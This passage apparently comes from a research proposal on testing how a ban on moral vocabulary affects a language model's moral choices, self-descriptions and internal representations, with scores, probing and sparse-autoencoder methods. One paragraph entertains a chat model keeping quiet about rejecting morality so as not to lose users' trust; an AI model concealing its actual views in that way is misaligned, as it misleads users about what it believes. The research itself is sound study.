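Controls matter most for the instruction ban, because a model's moral choices are sensitive to irrelevant text. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) put short unrelated stories, such as one about a foul smell, before simple moral choices. In a small Llama model, unpleasant stories lowered the probability of the moral option by more than 30% on average, and even neutral stories lowered it. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that retelling a dilemma from another perspective flipped more than a fifth of verdicts. The experiment therefore needs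 several wordings of both the ban and the control.

**Choices without moral words.** Shaw and colleagues used a format that suits this test. The model reads a situation, such as a hit-and-run, and answers A or B to help the victim or ignore them. If $p_f$ and $p_v$ are the probabilities of the options that follow and violate a moral rule, the score is

$$M = \frac{p_f}{p_f + p_v}$$

averaged over both orders of the options. The researcher would calculate a similar score *N* for prudential choices, such as whether to inspect the tent. The effect of the ban on moral choices in particular is then

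$$D = (M_{\text{ban}} - M_{\text{control}}) - (N_{\text{ban}} - N_{\text{control}})$$

If *M* and *N* both fall by the same amount, *D* is zero and the ban has weakened the model's judgment in general. A negative *D* means moral choices worsened more.

The model should answer once immediately and once after writing out its reasons. A mask can't change the immediate answer, because neither "A" nor "B" is on the banned list. If the mask shifts only the answer given after the reasons, the shift must come from the altered text. An instruction or a trained ban could change the immediate answer too, which would show that its effect doesn't depend on what the model writes.

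**Internal readings.** The researcher would run the same phrases, without the word "morally", through all the copies and compare the copies at every layer. In the original model, the researcher would find the direction that separates better phrases from worse ones and train a classifier to tell moral pairs from other kinds. If a trained copy still separates better from worse but the classifier stops working, the copy may still evaluate the act without representing it as a moral matter. Training might instead have moved the information to a direction that the old classifier can't detect, so the researcher would need to train a new classifier on the copy before drawing that conclusion.

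Sparse-autoencoder features could give a misleading picture of how a ban affects moral judgment. Liga and colleagues found that the features they had located with moral prompts mostly responded to the word "morally". They were almost as active on "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" as on a moral phrase, and nearly inactive on moral phrases without the word. If such a feature becomes less active under a ban, the reason may be only that the word is missing from the text. The scores for answer words also need correcting, because otherwise a lower probability of "wrong" would count as a weaker judgment even if "cruel" had replaced it.

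The researcher would ask each copy open questions about itself, such as whether it has views on how people treat each other and what it would do in the user's place, and would mainly count how often it announces that it has no moral views. Philosophers disagree about whether people who give up morality should say so. *Nonassertive Moral Abolitionism* argues that error theorists should abolish morality but keep quiet about it. Keeping quiet may also be safer for a chat model, since *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) speculates that an AI that openly treated human moral talk as false could lose people's trust.

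The researcher could then compare these answers with the choices. Suppose one trained copy describes itself as having no moral views but still chooses to help the hit-and-run victim as often as the control does, even when it has no practical reason to. The training would then have changed the model's description of itself without changing its preference for helping.
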